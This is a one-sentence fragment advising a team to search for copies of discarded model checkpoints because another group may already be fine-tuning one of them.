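The team should also look for copies of the discarded checkpoints, because another group may already have started fine-tuning one of them.
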